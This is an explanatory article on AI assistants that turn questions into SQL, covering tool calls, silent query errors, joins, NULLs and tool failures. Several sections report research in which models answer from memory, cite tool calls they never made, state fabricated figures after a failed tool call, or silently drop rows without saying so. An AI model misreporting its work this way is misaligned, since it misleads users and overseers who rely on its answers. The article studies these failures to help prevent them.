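# AI assistants that query databases: wrong answers, misplaced confidence and data exposure

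## How an assistant turns a question into a database answer

An AI database assistant takes a question in ordinary language, looks up the answer in an organisation's stored data and replies in prose. A sales manager might ask "What were paid sales in the North?" and get a figure, often with a chart and a link to the data behind it. The assistant combines a large language model, which generates text, including the query, with a database, which stores the records in tables and computes exactly what the query specifies. The query is usually in SQL, the standard language for databases made of tables, and researchers call turning a question into an SQL query "text-to-SQL".

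Some assistants write one query and stop. A data agent makes several requests to the database or to other programs, using each result to shape the next request. Vendors use the term loosely. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) complain in *Data Agents* that it covers both simple chatbots and products marketed as autonomous data scientists.

### A shop with four orders

Take a shop with three customers. Its database has a table called `customers`:

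| customer_id | name | region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | North |
| 2 | Ben | North |
| 3 | Cy | South |

A second table, `orders`, holds one row per order, with amounts in euros:

| order_id | customer_id | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 1 | 100 | paid |
| 102 | 1 | 50 | refunded |
| 103 | 2 | 200 | paid |
| 104 | 3 | 400 | paid |

A third table, `order_lines`, has one row for each item line on an order. Order 101 has two rows, order 102 has one, order 103 has three and order 104 has one, which makes seven in all.

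The schema is the list of these tables and their columns, with their names, types and links. The links matter most here because the manager's question needs both tables, since the amounts are only in `orders` and the regions are only in `customers`. Both tables have a `customer_id` column, which a query can use to match each order with the customer who placed it, an operation called a join.

### From the question to a tool call

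The language model can only produce text and has no connection to the shop's database. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the model instead writes a structured request, an ordinary application carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. This request is known as a tool call, and it can be used to run a database query, among other operations.

Before any of this, a developer has to describe the available tools to the model. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, each description contains a name, guidance on when and how to use the tool, and the parameters it accepts. The shop might offer `run_query`, with the guidance "runs a read-only SQL query on the shop database" and one parameter, the text of the query. It might also offer `draw_chart`. The model receives these descriptions with the schema and the manager's question. It never receives the code behind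 the tools, so it has to choose between them based only on their descriptions.

The model then generates the name of a tool and its arguments, in this case `run_query` and a complete SQL query. The application extracts the query, sends it to the database engine (the program that executes queries) and returns the resulting rows to the model. If the engine rejects the query, the application can instead return the error message with a flag that marks it as an error, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. The model then produces either another tool call or a final answer, and the application keeps running tool calls for as long as the model produces them.

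One call may be enough for the shop, but harder questions take many more. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, built a test in which every question needs data from at least two databases. One of their agents had four tools, which were `list_db` to see what was there, `query_db`, `execute_python` for further computation, and `return_answer`. Across the three agents they tested, the average question took nine to ten database queries and between 16 and 31 calls to the model. Schema lookups and sample queries, which the agents used to explore the data, made up 51% of the calls for the agent built on GPT-5.5 and 22% for the one built on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

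A real company's schema also rarely fits in a model's input. *QueryGPT* (Khune, Busch and Johnson, 2024) describes tables at Uber with more than 200 columns. Some took up 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models measure text), when the largest model available to the team accepted 32,000. Large deployments therefore search for relevant tables first, so the model often sees only part of the schema. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* (2026), OpenAI's internal agent converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with stored descriptions of tables, and gives the model only the closest matches.

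### The query, clause by clause

A correct query for the manager's question looks like this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
WHERE customers.region = 'North'
  AND orders.status = 'paid';
```

The query is easiest to read from the second line. `FROM orders` starts with the four orders. `JOIN customers ON ...` adds columns to each order from the customer whose `customer_id` matches. There are still four rows, but orders 101 and 102 now include Ada's name and region, 103 includes Ben's and 104 includes Cy's.

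`WHERE` keeps the rows that meet its conditions. The first condition removes order 104, because Cy is in the South. The second removes order 102, because the shop refunded it, which leaves orders 101 and 103. `SELECT` specifies what to return, and `SUM(orders.amount)` adds up the amounts in the remaining rows, 100 and 200, to get 300. Computing one value from many rows, such as a sum, count or average, is called aggregation.

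The database returns a single cell containing 300, with no currency sign and no mention of the North or of refunds. The model adds those details from the question, the schema and its earlier query when it writes "Paid sales in the North were 300 euros".

If the manager wants a chart, the model can write a second query that groups the paid orders by region. This query returns 300 for the North and 400 for the South, and the model can then generate a call to `draw_chart` with those values, a chart type and a title. It can also name its source, here the `orders` and `customers` tables. OpenAI's agent returns the SQL it ran and the tables it used along with the answer. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) add in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* that it links to the underlying results so that a user can inspect them.

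### What is computed and what is generated

The database engine is the deterministic part. It returns the same rows whenever it runs the same query on the same data, although their order may vary if the query does not specify one. Its arithmetic is also reliable, so when it returns a total of 300, the amounts in the selected rows add up to 300.

The model generates nearly everything else: the choice of tool, the query, the decision to stop or go on, the wording of the reply, the instructions for the chart, and usually the citation. It even generates the "300" in the final sentence, after reading the figure in the tool result. The ordinary software in between, such as the application that relays the calls and the library that draws the bars, relays or draws whatever it receives.

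An assistant may also write different queries for the same question at different times, so one correct answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. Uber's engineers found that repeating the same evaluation on an unchanged QueryGPT could give different results, and they learned not to read much into differences of about 5%.

Users therefore tend to overestimate how much of the answer the database engine makes reliable. The engine reliably returns the rows that match a query, but the model translates the question into that query and the rows into prose, so the answer also depends on the model doing both correctly.

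### From baseball scores to data agents

People have wanted to query databases in plain English for about as long as databases have existed. *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) lists BASEBALL, from 1961, among the early systems. It answered questions about one season of American League games, according to *Practical Approach to Knowledge-based Question Answering with Natural Language Understanding* (2007). LUNAR let geologists query chemical analyses of the Apollo moon rocks, and LADDER, in the late 1970s, answered questions about US Navy ships.

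The relational model, which the computer scientist Edgar Codd introduced in the 1970s, made tables the only storage structure, and simple query languages such as SQL followed. Natural-language interfaces were a popular research subject by the mid-1980s, and in 1985 the consultancy Ovum predicted they would be a standard option within two years. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995) still classed them as "research or exotic systems" in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*.

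These systems struggled partly because they took a lot of work to set up. LADDER, for example, needed a new grammar for every application. Users also could not tell which phrasings would work. A system called Masque could handle countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but not countries "bordering the Baltic and Sweden". Meanwhile, forms and graphical menus did much of the same job more easily.

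Later researchers used neural networks and large public collections of questions paired with reference queries, such as WikiSQL, Spider and BIRD. Language models then removed most of the old restrictions on phrasing. They accept typos, fragments and follow-up questions, and they almost always produce some query.

QueryGPT, which began at an Uber hackathon in May 2023, illustrates how the first company tools worked. One model call sorted the question into a business area, such as trips or advertising. Another proposed tables, which the user could confirm or correct. A third removed irrelevant columns, and a fourth wrote the SQL with an explanation. The tool gave the user this query rather than its result. By September 2024, a limited release had about 300 daily users, and about 78% of users said it saved them time. Ma and colleagues write that QueryGPT handles over 1.2 million queries a month,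 but Uber gives that figure for its entire data platform.

OpenAI's agent runs its queries itself. In January 2026 the company's data platform held 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and had more than 3,500 internal users. By May, according to ByteByteGo, it held 1.5 exabytes in 90,000 datasets and had about 4,000 users. These figures describe the platform, and the agent's user count is less precise. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* says that thousands of employees use the agent every day, for charts and dashboards as well as long written reports.

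Luo and colleagues place such systems on a scale from level 0, where people do all the work, to level 5, where the system is fully autonomous. QueryGPT, as Uber described it, fits level 1, where the software makes suggestions and a person runs and verifies them. At level 2, the software calls database engines and plotting libraries itself, within a workflow that people designed. At level 3, it also designs the workflow, under human supervision. Each step up removes a point at which someone would have read the SQL.

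### Error messages, abstentions and silent errors

If the model writes `orders.total` when the shop's column is `orders.amount`, the database engine returns an error. QueryGPT produced mistakes of this kind, referring to tables and columns that did not exist. Software can detect these mistakes without knowing what the user meant, and an agent can often correct the query on its next turn.

An abstention is a decision not to show an answer because the evidence for it is too weak. If the manager asks for profit in the North, a well-designed assistant will give no figure and will report that the shop's tables contain no costs.

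If the correct query loses its last condition, which requires `status` to be `'paid'`, it is still valid SQL. The engine adds Ada's refunded 50 euros to the total and returns 350, and the model writes "Paid sales in the North were 350 euros". This is a silent error, a wrong result from a query that ran without an error message. Much of the research literature calls it a "semantic error". *TAHOE* (2026) distinguishes invalid SQL, which the database engine exposes, from queries that run but return incorrect data, which need a known right answer or a human check to detect.

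An empty result can reveal an error in a query that runs normally. Uber's engineers saw QueryGPT filter for trips with the status "Finished" when the database used "Completed", so the query found nothing. OpenAI's agent investigates and tries again when an intermediate result is empty. But this clue can disappear while an error remains. *SQLens* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) works through a question about how many women opened accounts at a bank's Jesenik branch. The right answer is 26, but the generated query returned 0. It searched for a branch value that matched no row, looked for the gender "Female" where the database stores "F", and joined clients to accounts through columns that do not correspond. With only the first two faults fixed, the query returns 23, which is still wrong but looks plausible.

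Silent errors also make up most of the mistakes that good systems still make. *Reward Blindness* (2026) reports Gong and colleagues' error counts for four text-to-SQL systems on the same 1,534 BIRD questions. With a plain prompt, 589 of 684 wrong queries (86%) were semantic errors. For CHESS, the most accurate of the four, 490 of 497 were (99%). All four systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the totals are out of date. The pattern probably still holds, because a system can use an error message to repair a failed query but gets no such signal when a query returns a plausible wrong number.

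The database engine cannot catch the error because it receives only the query, not the question. Asking the model to review its own work is of limited help because, as Gong and colleagues note, models tend to favour their own output and so miss many errors. The user did not know the answer before asking, so they have nothing to compare 350 with.

Knowing SQL does not reliably protect users from wrong answers. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 tasks each to twenty people who could write SQL, half of whom used a commercial assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant blocked queries that failed to run, but let through queries that ran and returned wrong results. Most wrong answers in the study came from queries that ran without errors and returned a plausible table. In the 11 sessions with usable audio, a participant's approving remarks during a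 task did not reliably predict a correct answer.

The ten people who used the assistant saw one generated query at a time and could edit it. A data agent may run ten queries and make a mistake in the sixth, and the result of that query may appear only as part of the final result. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) draws the same contrast when discussing privacy. A simple interface issues one query that the user could read, while a more autonomous agent picks its sources and combines results without anyone inspecting each step.

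## Choosing the wrong tool or data source

Before any SQL runs, a data agent must choose whether to call a tool, which tool to call, which database and table to read, and what arguments to send. A mistake in any of these choices can lead to a wrong figure even if the SQL is correct.

Suppose the shop has since given its assistant a `search_documents` tool, which searches presentations and emails, and access to a second database, which holds a copy of `orders` that a developer made in March and never updated. The model needs a tool to answer the manager's question about paid sales in the North, because the figure exists only in the shop's records. It should choose `run_query` over `search_documents` and the live database over the March copy, and its query has to contain the right region and status.

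### Types of tool-call error

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, sorted the mistakes they saw in existing tests of tool use into five groups: a real but unsuitable tool, a tool that does not exist, a missing or wrong argument name, a wrong argument value, and a fault outside the model, such as a timeout. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, also counted calls that a model should have made and didn't, and calls it made for no reason. In the shop, the model's own errors might look like this:

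| Error | Example | Error message? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing call | The model gives a sales figure without querying anything | No |
| Extra call | The manager asks what "refunded" means and the model queries `orders` | No |
| Unsuitable tool | The model searches documents for a figure that only a table holds | No |
| Non-existent tool | The model calls `get_sales`, which the shop does not have | Yes |
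| Wrong data source | The query reads the March copy of `orders` | No |
| Missing argument | The model calls `run_query` without a query | Yes |
| Wrong argument name | The model labels the query `sql` when the tool expects `query` | Usually |
| Wrong argument value | The query asks for the South | No |

Neither scheme has a separate category for choosing the wrong data source. The table name is part of the SQL, which is passed to the tool as an argument, so tool-use researchers would probably record the use of the March copy as a wrong argument value. Ma and colleagues found that wrong data selection caused only a minority of their agents' failures, but this kind of error is hard to notice because a total from the March copy looks like any other total.

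Software reliably stops only the errors that break a tool's formal rules. The document search is harder to catch because it may appear to work. A presentation from last month could easily contain a sales figure for the North, perhaps with refunds included, and the model can then cite a real document for that figure.

### Answering from memory

A language model can complete the sentence "Paid sales in the North were" without querying the database. If the company is large and listed, the model may reproduce a real figure from an old annual report, but the shop's sales figures were not in its training data, so any figure it generates without a query is invented.

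Soni measured how often models skip a tool call they need. He gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool and 250 that did not, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each mock tool returned a value that differed from the one a model would probably remember, so Soni could tell from the answer whether the model had used the tool's result. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used the result properly on 86% of the 750 questions, and skipped the call on 12%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, skipped it on 29%. Of the 19 models, 18 skipped calls more often than they ignored results.

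Some models called the tool and then answered with a different value from the one it returned. This happened on under 6% of questions for all but two older Llama models. Finance was the worst area. On a strict automatic check, the median model left the returned value out of 12% of finance answers, compared with less than 1% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and market values may compete with the tool's figures. If so, a question about a famous company's revenue is riskier than one about the shop's orders.

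Two other models, which Soni left out of the ranking, made no valid tool calls on these questions. Some of their answers still cited a tool ("Per" followed by its name) and gave plausible values. A parsing fault may explain one model's missing calls, but a reader could not have told from the answers that the calls were missing.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess when they lack a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4%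 for Gemini 4 Argon. Newer models do not always guess less. The rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but was higher again for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates come from a test of recall, not of database assistants. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, models answer its 3,000 open-answer questions without tools. The rates also exclude the questions a model answered correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, so its 11% rate applies only to the remaining 42% and amounts to about 5% of the whole test. The rates matter for a data agent mainly when it skips a tool call or a call fails. Even then they are only a rough guide, because the questions are about general facts and not one company's sales.

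### Errors in tools and arguments

*What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent studies that used a database agent, with 8,199 runs. The researchers tested 40 models in LibreDB Studio, an open-source SQL client that they develop. The agent is part of a released product, but the runs were their own tests, on one laptop with a small sample database. All but one of the models were free to download and ran locally, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

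The runs delivered an answer 61% of the time. To count, a run had to produce what its task required, and any report had to cite results the run had obtained, but the figures did not have to be correct.

Small models might be expected to fail by never getting started. In fact, 76% of the 2,100 failed runs that the researchers analysed had used at least one tool. They divided the failures into four classes:

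| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Used tools but never delivered a result | 36% |
| Ran out of time | 26% |
| Filed a report that did not pass the final check | 21% |
| Used no tool | 17% |

The order of these classes depends on which models are in the sample, but the finding that most failed runs had used a tool is more robust.

Soni's results seem to conflict with this, since skipped calls were his most common failure. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers counted. If a model writes a tool call into its reply as ordinary text, the call doesn't run. Soni counts this as a skipped call, while Bozoğlan and colleagues count it as a failure to deliver. They found a complete call of this kind in 27 of the 69 final messages they examined. Their agent could also try again after a refusal, which Soni's single-turn test did not allow.

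The server rejected 14,008 tool calls, and only 8% of these were database errors. Most (69%) were calls to `compose_report`, which files the final report and requires a list of claims with evidence for each. In a call to another tool, which recommends query changes, one model put an SQL statement in a field called `change`, labelled its explanation `reason` instead of `rationale`, and supplied a single piece of evidence instead of a list. All the values were correct, but the server reported three missing fields, and the model made the same mistake four times.

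*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) also reports problems with complicated arguments, but in a very different setting. It describes a pipeline at Apple that generates test scenarios for agents from tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools and data sources. No agent ran in this study. One model wrote the scenarios, including the expected tool calls, and other models graded them. The main fault was wrong argument values. Across seven sets of tools, scores fell as the number of arguments per tool rose (correlation −0.60). Seven is a very small sample, but the pattern also held, more weakly, across 222 individual tools (−0.29).

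Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, tested 24 models on tasks drawn from 3,571 real web services. Calls to non-existent tools, missing arguments and wrong arguments were again common. The dataset is built for benchmarking and training, so the results show which errors models make but not how often a database assistant makes them in actual use.

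### Overlapping descriptions and long lists

An assistant's choice between two tools is close to arbitrary when both descriptions fit the question. If `search_documents` "finds information about the business" and `run_query` "retrieves business data", either would suit a question about sales. Zhang and Zhu included services with similar names or outputs to test this. Huang and colleagues made their test harder by adding tools the task did not need and making the documentation worse.

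LibreDB Studio's agent had to finish a data analysis with two overlapping tools, `present_answer` and `compose_report`. The server required a field called `presentation` on the first and rejected it on the second. One very small model put the field on the wrong tool. The server replied with an instruction to remove the field but didn't mention where it belonged, and the run then failed because it had no presented answer. The model failed all five of its data-analysis runs for this reason, although it passed all five runs of every other kind of task.

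It is less clear that a long list of tools does harm by itself. More tools mean more near-duplicates, and their descriptions take up room in the model's input. But in the Agent Seer study, larger sets of tools scored slightly better (correlation +0.40). The lowest-scoring set, for the version-control program Git, had 33 tools with an average of 11 arguments each, while a set of 56 simpler tools for controlling a web browser did well. This evidence is thin, but it favors simplifying the arguments before shortening the list.

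The same problem occurs with tables on a larger scale. If the search for relevant tables returns the March copy of `orders` but misses the live table, the model cannot choose the correct one.

### What models do after a failed call

After a failed call, a model can retry, switch to another tool or source, report the failure, or answer as if the call had succeeded. The best response depends on the fault. Retrying may work if the database was briefly locked, but it won't help if a table is missing.

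Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, broke tools on purpose to see which of these agents would do. Their four agents had eight tools, including SQL queries on a real database, and 30 tasks that each had another route to the answer. Over 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents reached the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. DeepSeek-V4 did best on both measures. None of the four was among the leading models of late 2026, but the type of fault mattered more than the model:

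| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | Failure reported or no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Garbled output | 56% | 16% | 28% |
| Database locked | 55% | 6% | 39% |
| Permission denied | 7% | 15% | 78% |

Partial results are the dangerous fault for a database user. In one run, the tool returned only half the rows and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars, when the correct total was 48,750. The 38% figure probably understates the risk, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. When agents hit a permission error, they mostly gave up, which may be what the data's owner wants in a company.

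Kaynar and colleagues found that agents were less likely to give a false answer after many failed attempts than after few. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times gave a false answer in 7% of cases, compared with 21% for those that retried once or not at all. The persistent agents rarely succeeded (11%), but they usually reported the failure. Where the tool returned partial or garbled data, 91% of runs repeated the call at most once because the agents had accepted the data as complete.

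In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the failure message. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then an older model, to call a tool that never returned a usable value. When the result carried the status "error", the model never misreported it under their standard instructions. When the status was "ok" and the value was blacked out, 45% of replies either stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding one. Across all the failures, the rate was 14%.

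Incomplete results caused the most false answers for Kaynar and colleagues but only 3.5% for Sethi and colleagues, because the missing data was different. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the one value the user wanted, which left an obvious gap. Half a table of orders has no obvious gap, so the model can add up the remaining rows and give the wrong total. A query tool that limits its output to the first 1,000 rows without a warning creates the same problem.

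### Which remedies work

Some practical evidence suggests that making tools clearer and more tolerant of mistakes helps. Bozoğlan and colleagues made five changes to their server. For example, it now accepts some misnamed fields when the meaning is clear, and explains where a misplaced field belongs. With no change to the models or their instructions, six models gained between 6 and 21 passes out of 30. The changes probably helped less than these gains suggest, because the researchers picked models that had scored badly, which tend to do better when retested anyway, and some of the earlier scores mixed results from different days and settings.

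Typed arguments, which accept only a certain kind of value, prevent a narrower set of errors. The shop could replace free SQL for this question with a tool called `paid_sales`, whose only argument is a region from a fixed list. The model could no longer invent a region or forget the refund condition, but it could still choose the wrong region, such as "South". Bozoğlan and colleagues describe a pilot by Sigdel and Baral in which formal argument definitions reduced malformed calls but not valid calls with the wrong content. The pilot tested only one model, which completed no tasks under any condition. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) later simulated 6,800 tasks with deliberate faults. The methods that used argument definitions, which were fixed rules rather than language models, recovered better from some faults, but overall success remained limited.

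For questions that ask for a number, an application can force a tool call, which removes the skipped calls that dominated Soni's results. It should not force one for every question, since the Llama 3.1 models in his test already called tools on 78% and 98% of questions that needed none. A forced call also does not guarantee that the model will use the result properly, as Sethi and colleagues' 14% came entirely from forced calls. Similarly, in mathematics, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, gave seven models a tool for running code, and average accuracy rose from 38% to 43% while the quality of the written reasoning fell.

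Visible failure messages have the strongest evidence and are easy to add. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the model's instructions, requiring it to write whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and misreporting fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. None of the nine popular agent frameworks they examined included instructions for handling tool failures.

The model that misplaced the same three fields four times shows that an error message may not be enough to get the next call right. A failed call can even make a model more likely to repeat it. Bozoğlan and colleagues cite an experiment by Gumaan on very small models, in which the probability of repeating a call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 after it had failed. Replacing the failed call in the conversation with a description of the problem removed 76% of the repetition. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) used a related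 method in mathematics. They deleted failed calls from the conversation once the model had fixed them, and made the model start afresh when it got stuck. A small model's accuracy on contest problems rose from 62% to 73%.

Kaynar and colleagues tried a second, stronger model as a monitor, together with ordinary code that compared the final answer with the tool results. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56% of runs, and false answers fell from 17% to 11%. The monitor made about six extra model calls per run. The code could recompute a total, but only from the rows the agent had retrieved, so a correct sum of half the orders would still pass. To catch this error, the database tool has to report how many rows matched the query and whether it returned them all.

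## Queries that run but compute the wrong number

An agent that finds the right tables and reads every matching row can still calculate the wrong figure. Before running a query, a database engine checks that the syntax is valid, the tables and columns exist, and the operations suit the data types. A query that counts the same order twice in a total passes these checks because the schema doesn't specify that an order should count only once.

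Few wrong queries raise an error when they run. *ErrorLLM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in a pilot that only 3% did. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) counted 9 that did among 667 wrong BIRD queries from CodeS, a model built for SQL.

Giving a model better information about the schema prevents most visible errors, but not all wrong results. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions about a standard sample database of customers, orders and order lines. Without the schema, 488 queries failed with an error message. When the researchers supplied lists of columns and checked every column name, only 13 failed, while 313 returned the right result and 174 ran but returned a wrong one.

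The examples below start from the shop's original four orders each time, even where one of them adds a row.

### Joins that repeat or lose rows

Suppose the manager asks for paid sales in the North and the number of item lines they contained. The model adds `order_lines` to the query from the first section:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount), COUNT(*)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
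JOIN order_lines ON orders.order_id = order_lines.order_id
WHERE customers.region = 'North'
  AND orders.status = 'paid';
```

The query returns 800 euros and five lines. The five is right, but the sales figure should be 300. The rows behind the total, with a price for each line, show why:

| order_id | orders.amount | order_lines.price |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | 60 |
| 101 | 100 | 40 |
| 103 | 200 | 100 |
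| 103 | 200 | 70 |
| 103 | 200 | 30 |

A join produces one row for every matching pair. Order 101 has two lines, so its 100 euros appear twice, and the 200 euros of order 103 appear three times. Engineers call this a fan-out. It repeats only the order's columns, because the order is on the "one" side of a one-to-many link. Each line still appears once, so `SUM(order_lines.price)` correctly gives 300. The engine raises no error because one-to-many joins are often intended.

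The error is harder to notice in an average. The average paid order in the North is 150 euros, and the same join gives 160, which few managers would question. A common repair, `SUM(DISTINCT orders.amount)`, returns the correct total of 300 here only because the two amounts differ. If Ben had also spent 100 euros, it would return 100 instead of 200. The safe method is to add up the orders first and count the lines separately.

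The multiplier can be much larger than in the shop example. *Design queries that survive review*, a course from the software vendor Bruin, converts a year of sales into dollars using a table of daily exchange rates. The correct total is 258,645.94 dollars. A query that matches rates to sales by date but not by currency attaches every rate for that day to each sale and returns 1,324,631.05, exactly five times the unconverted total.

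Joins can also lose rows, because an ordinary join drops any row without a match in the other table. If the shop makes an 80-euro counter sale and records no customer, total paid sales are 780 euros, but a query that joins `orders` to `customers` returns 700. A left join, which keeps unmatched rows from the first table, would return 780. Both joins are valid SQL, and the engine can't determine which one answers the question. Liu and colleagues give the example of a list of all students "including students who haven't taken any courses", where an ordinary join leaves those students out.

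Untidy identifiers have the same effect. For their benchmark, Ma and colleagues added trailing spaces to a quarter of the ID fields in a set of sales records, to imitate what they had seen in companies. A plain join treats an ID with a trailing space as a different ID and silently drops the record. An agent may also discard rows on purpose. *Silent SQL Errors in AI-Generated Code*, a practitioner's note, describes how Claude Code built a tidy set of company tables but left out every row with a missing organisation ID, without telling anyone.

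Some databases have two routes between the same tables. In one of Gong and colleagues' bank examples, the correct query looks up the district in a client's own record. The generated query goes from the client to an account and looks up the account's district instead. Every link on that route is valid, and the answer is correct for clients whose account is in the district where they live.

### Calculations at the wrong level

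The manager now wants the average paid order across the whole shop. The three paid orders are 100, 200 and 400 euros, so the answer is 233.33. A model that has just produced a regional breakdown may build on it:

```sql
SELECT AVG(regional_average)
FROM (SELECT AVG(orders.amount) AS regional_average
      FROM orders
      JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.customer_id
      WHERE orders.status = 'paid'
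      GROUP BY customers.region) AS regions;
```

The North averages 150 and the South 400, so this query returns 275. The South's single order counts as much as the North's two combined. The engine has correctly averaged the regional averages, but that would be the right figure for a different question.

One of Ma and colleagues' agents made this mistake when asked which decade's books had the highest average rating across all reviews. It averaged the ratings for each book and then averaged those results by decade, so a book with two reviews counted as much as one with two thousand. Averaging daily percentages has the same flaw, because a quiet day counts as much as a busy one.

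Grouping can also leave out zeros. A query that groups sales by week returns no row for a week without sales, so an average of the rows covers only weeks with sales. Bruin's course has a table of 424 combinations of week and product category, 128 of them with no revenue. Averaging only the other 296 would overstate average revenue per combination by 43%.

A query can also use the wrong formula for the quantity it is meant to measure. In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) read 236 queries that a GPT-4o agent had written and run successfully. When asked for the total paid back on a loan, the agent added the amount borrowed to the sum of the monthly payments, even though those payments already covered it. When asked which intersections had the highest fatality rate, it ranked them by total deaths, which put busy intersections at the top. These queries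 ran because all the columns hold numbers, which the database engine can add or sort in any combination.

### Blanks and placeholder codes

Databases mark a missing value with NULL, which is different from zero and from empty text. If three customers review a product and the stored ratings are 5, 1 and NULL, `AVG(rating)` returns 3, because SQL leaves the NULL out of both the sum and the count. If the model replaces NULLs with zeros, using `AVG(COALESCE(rating, 0))`, the result is 2.

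The average of 3 is right here because the third customer gave no rating. If the three values were a product's daily sales and the blank meant that nothing had sold, the right average would be 2. SQL skips the blank in both cases and gives no warning. `COUNT(rating)` also skips it and returns 2, while `COUNT(*)` counts every row and returns 3.

Many older systems store a code such as -1 or 999 where a value is unknown. The database engine treats -1 as an ordinary number, so the ratings 5, 1 and -1 average 1.67 instead of 3. The error is even harder to notice in a total. If Ben has placed another order and the shop has stored it as paid with an amount of -1 because the price is still unknown, paid sales in the North come to 299 euros instead of 300.

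Blanks can also make filters drop rows they should keep. SQL treats any comparison with NULL as "unknown", and `WHERE` keeps only rows for which the condition is true. Suppose the shop adds a 60-euro order with a blank (NULL) status, and the manager asks for the value of all orders not marked as refunded. The condition `status <> 'refunded'` drops the new order, so the query returns 700 instead of 760.

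A blank in a list can cause a worse error. Suppose a fourth customer, Dee, has never ordered anything, and the manager asks how many customers have no orders. The condition `customer_id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders)` correctly finds one. After a single counter sale is recorded with no customer ID, it finds none, because comparing Dee's ID with the blank gives "unknown". *LLMs and SQL*, a course page from Stanford's CS145, recommends removing blanks from the list as a precaution.

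### Filters that keep the wrong rows

A ratio needs the same period above and below the line. Suppose the shop also logs website visits, with 50 in February, and that customers placed two of the four orders in February and two in January. The manager asks what percentage of February visits led to an order:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders)
       / (SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits
          WHERE visit_date >= '2026-02-01'
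            AND visit_date < '2026-03-01');
```

The query returns 8%, but the correct figure is 4%. It counts visits from February only but orders from both months. Each half is a valid query on its own, and the database engine does not compare their dates.

A mismatch between date formats can make a filter useless. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a query looks for courses that started after `'01/01/23'` in a database that writes dates as `2023-01-01`. If the database stores these dates as text, it compares them alphabetically. Every date that begins with 1 or 2 comes after one that begins with 0, so courses that started before 2023 pass the filter too.

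Other mistakes fit into a single condition. The last example in this table assumes that Ben also has an unpaid order of 90 euros:

| Question | Faulty condition | Result | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of refunded and paid orders in the North | `region = 'North' AND status = 'refunded' OR status = 'paid'` | 750 | 350 |
| Number of customers with no refunded order | `status <> 'refunded'` | 3 | 2 |
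| Largest order in the North | `region = 'North' AND amount = (SELECT MAX(amount) FROM orders)` | no rows | 200 |
| Paid sales in the North | `status = 'paid' AND customer_id = (SELECT customer_id FROM customers WHERE region = 'North')` | 100 | 300 |
| Paid sales in the North | `region = 'North' AND status LIKE '%paid%'` | 390 | 300 |

In the first condition, SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so the region filter applies only to refunded orders and Cy's 400 euros are wrongly included. Brackets around the two statuses would fix it. A human-written BIRD reference query makes the same mistake. It is meant to count patients born after 1980 with abnormal blood results, but without brackets it includes older patients whose results were low. The query also counts the limits of the normal range as abnormal, which is the fault Liu and colleagues list it for.

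The second condition removes refunded orders, not customers who had a refund. Ada stays in the count because her other order was paid. Stanford's CS145 course gives an example with four music listeners, one of whom has never played a Taylor Swift song. A query that only filters out Taylor Swift songs returns all four, because the other three have also played other songs.

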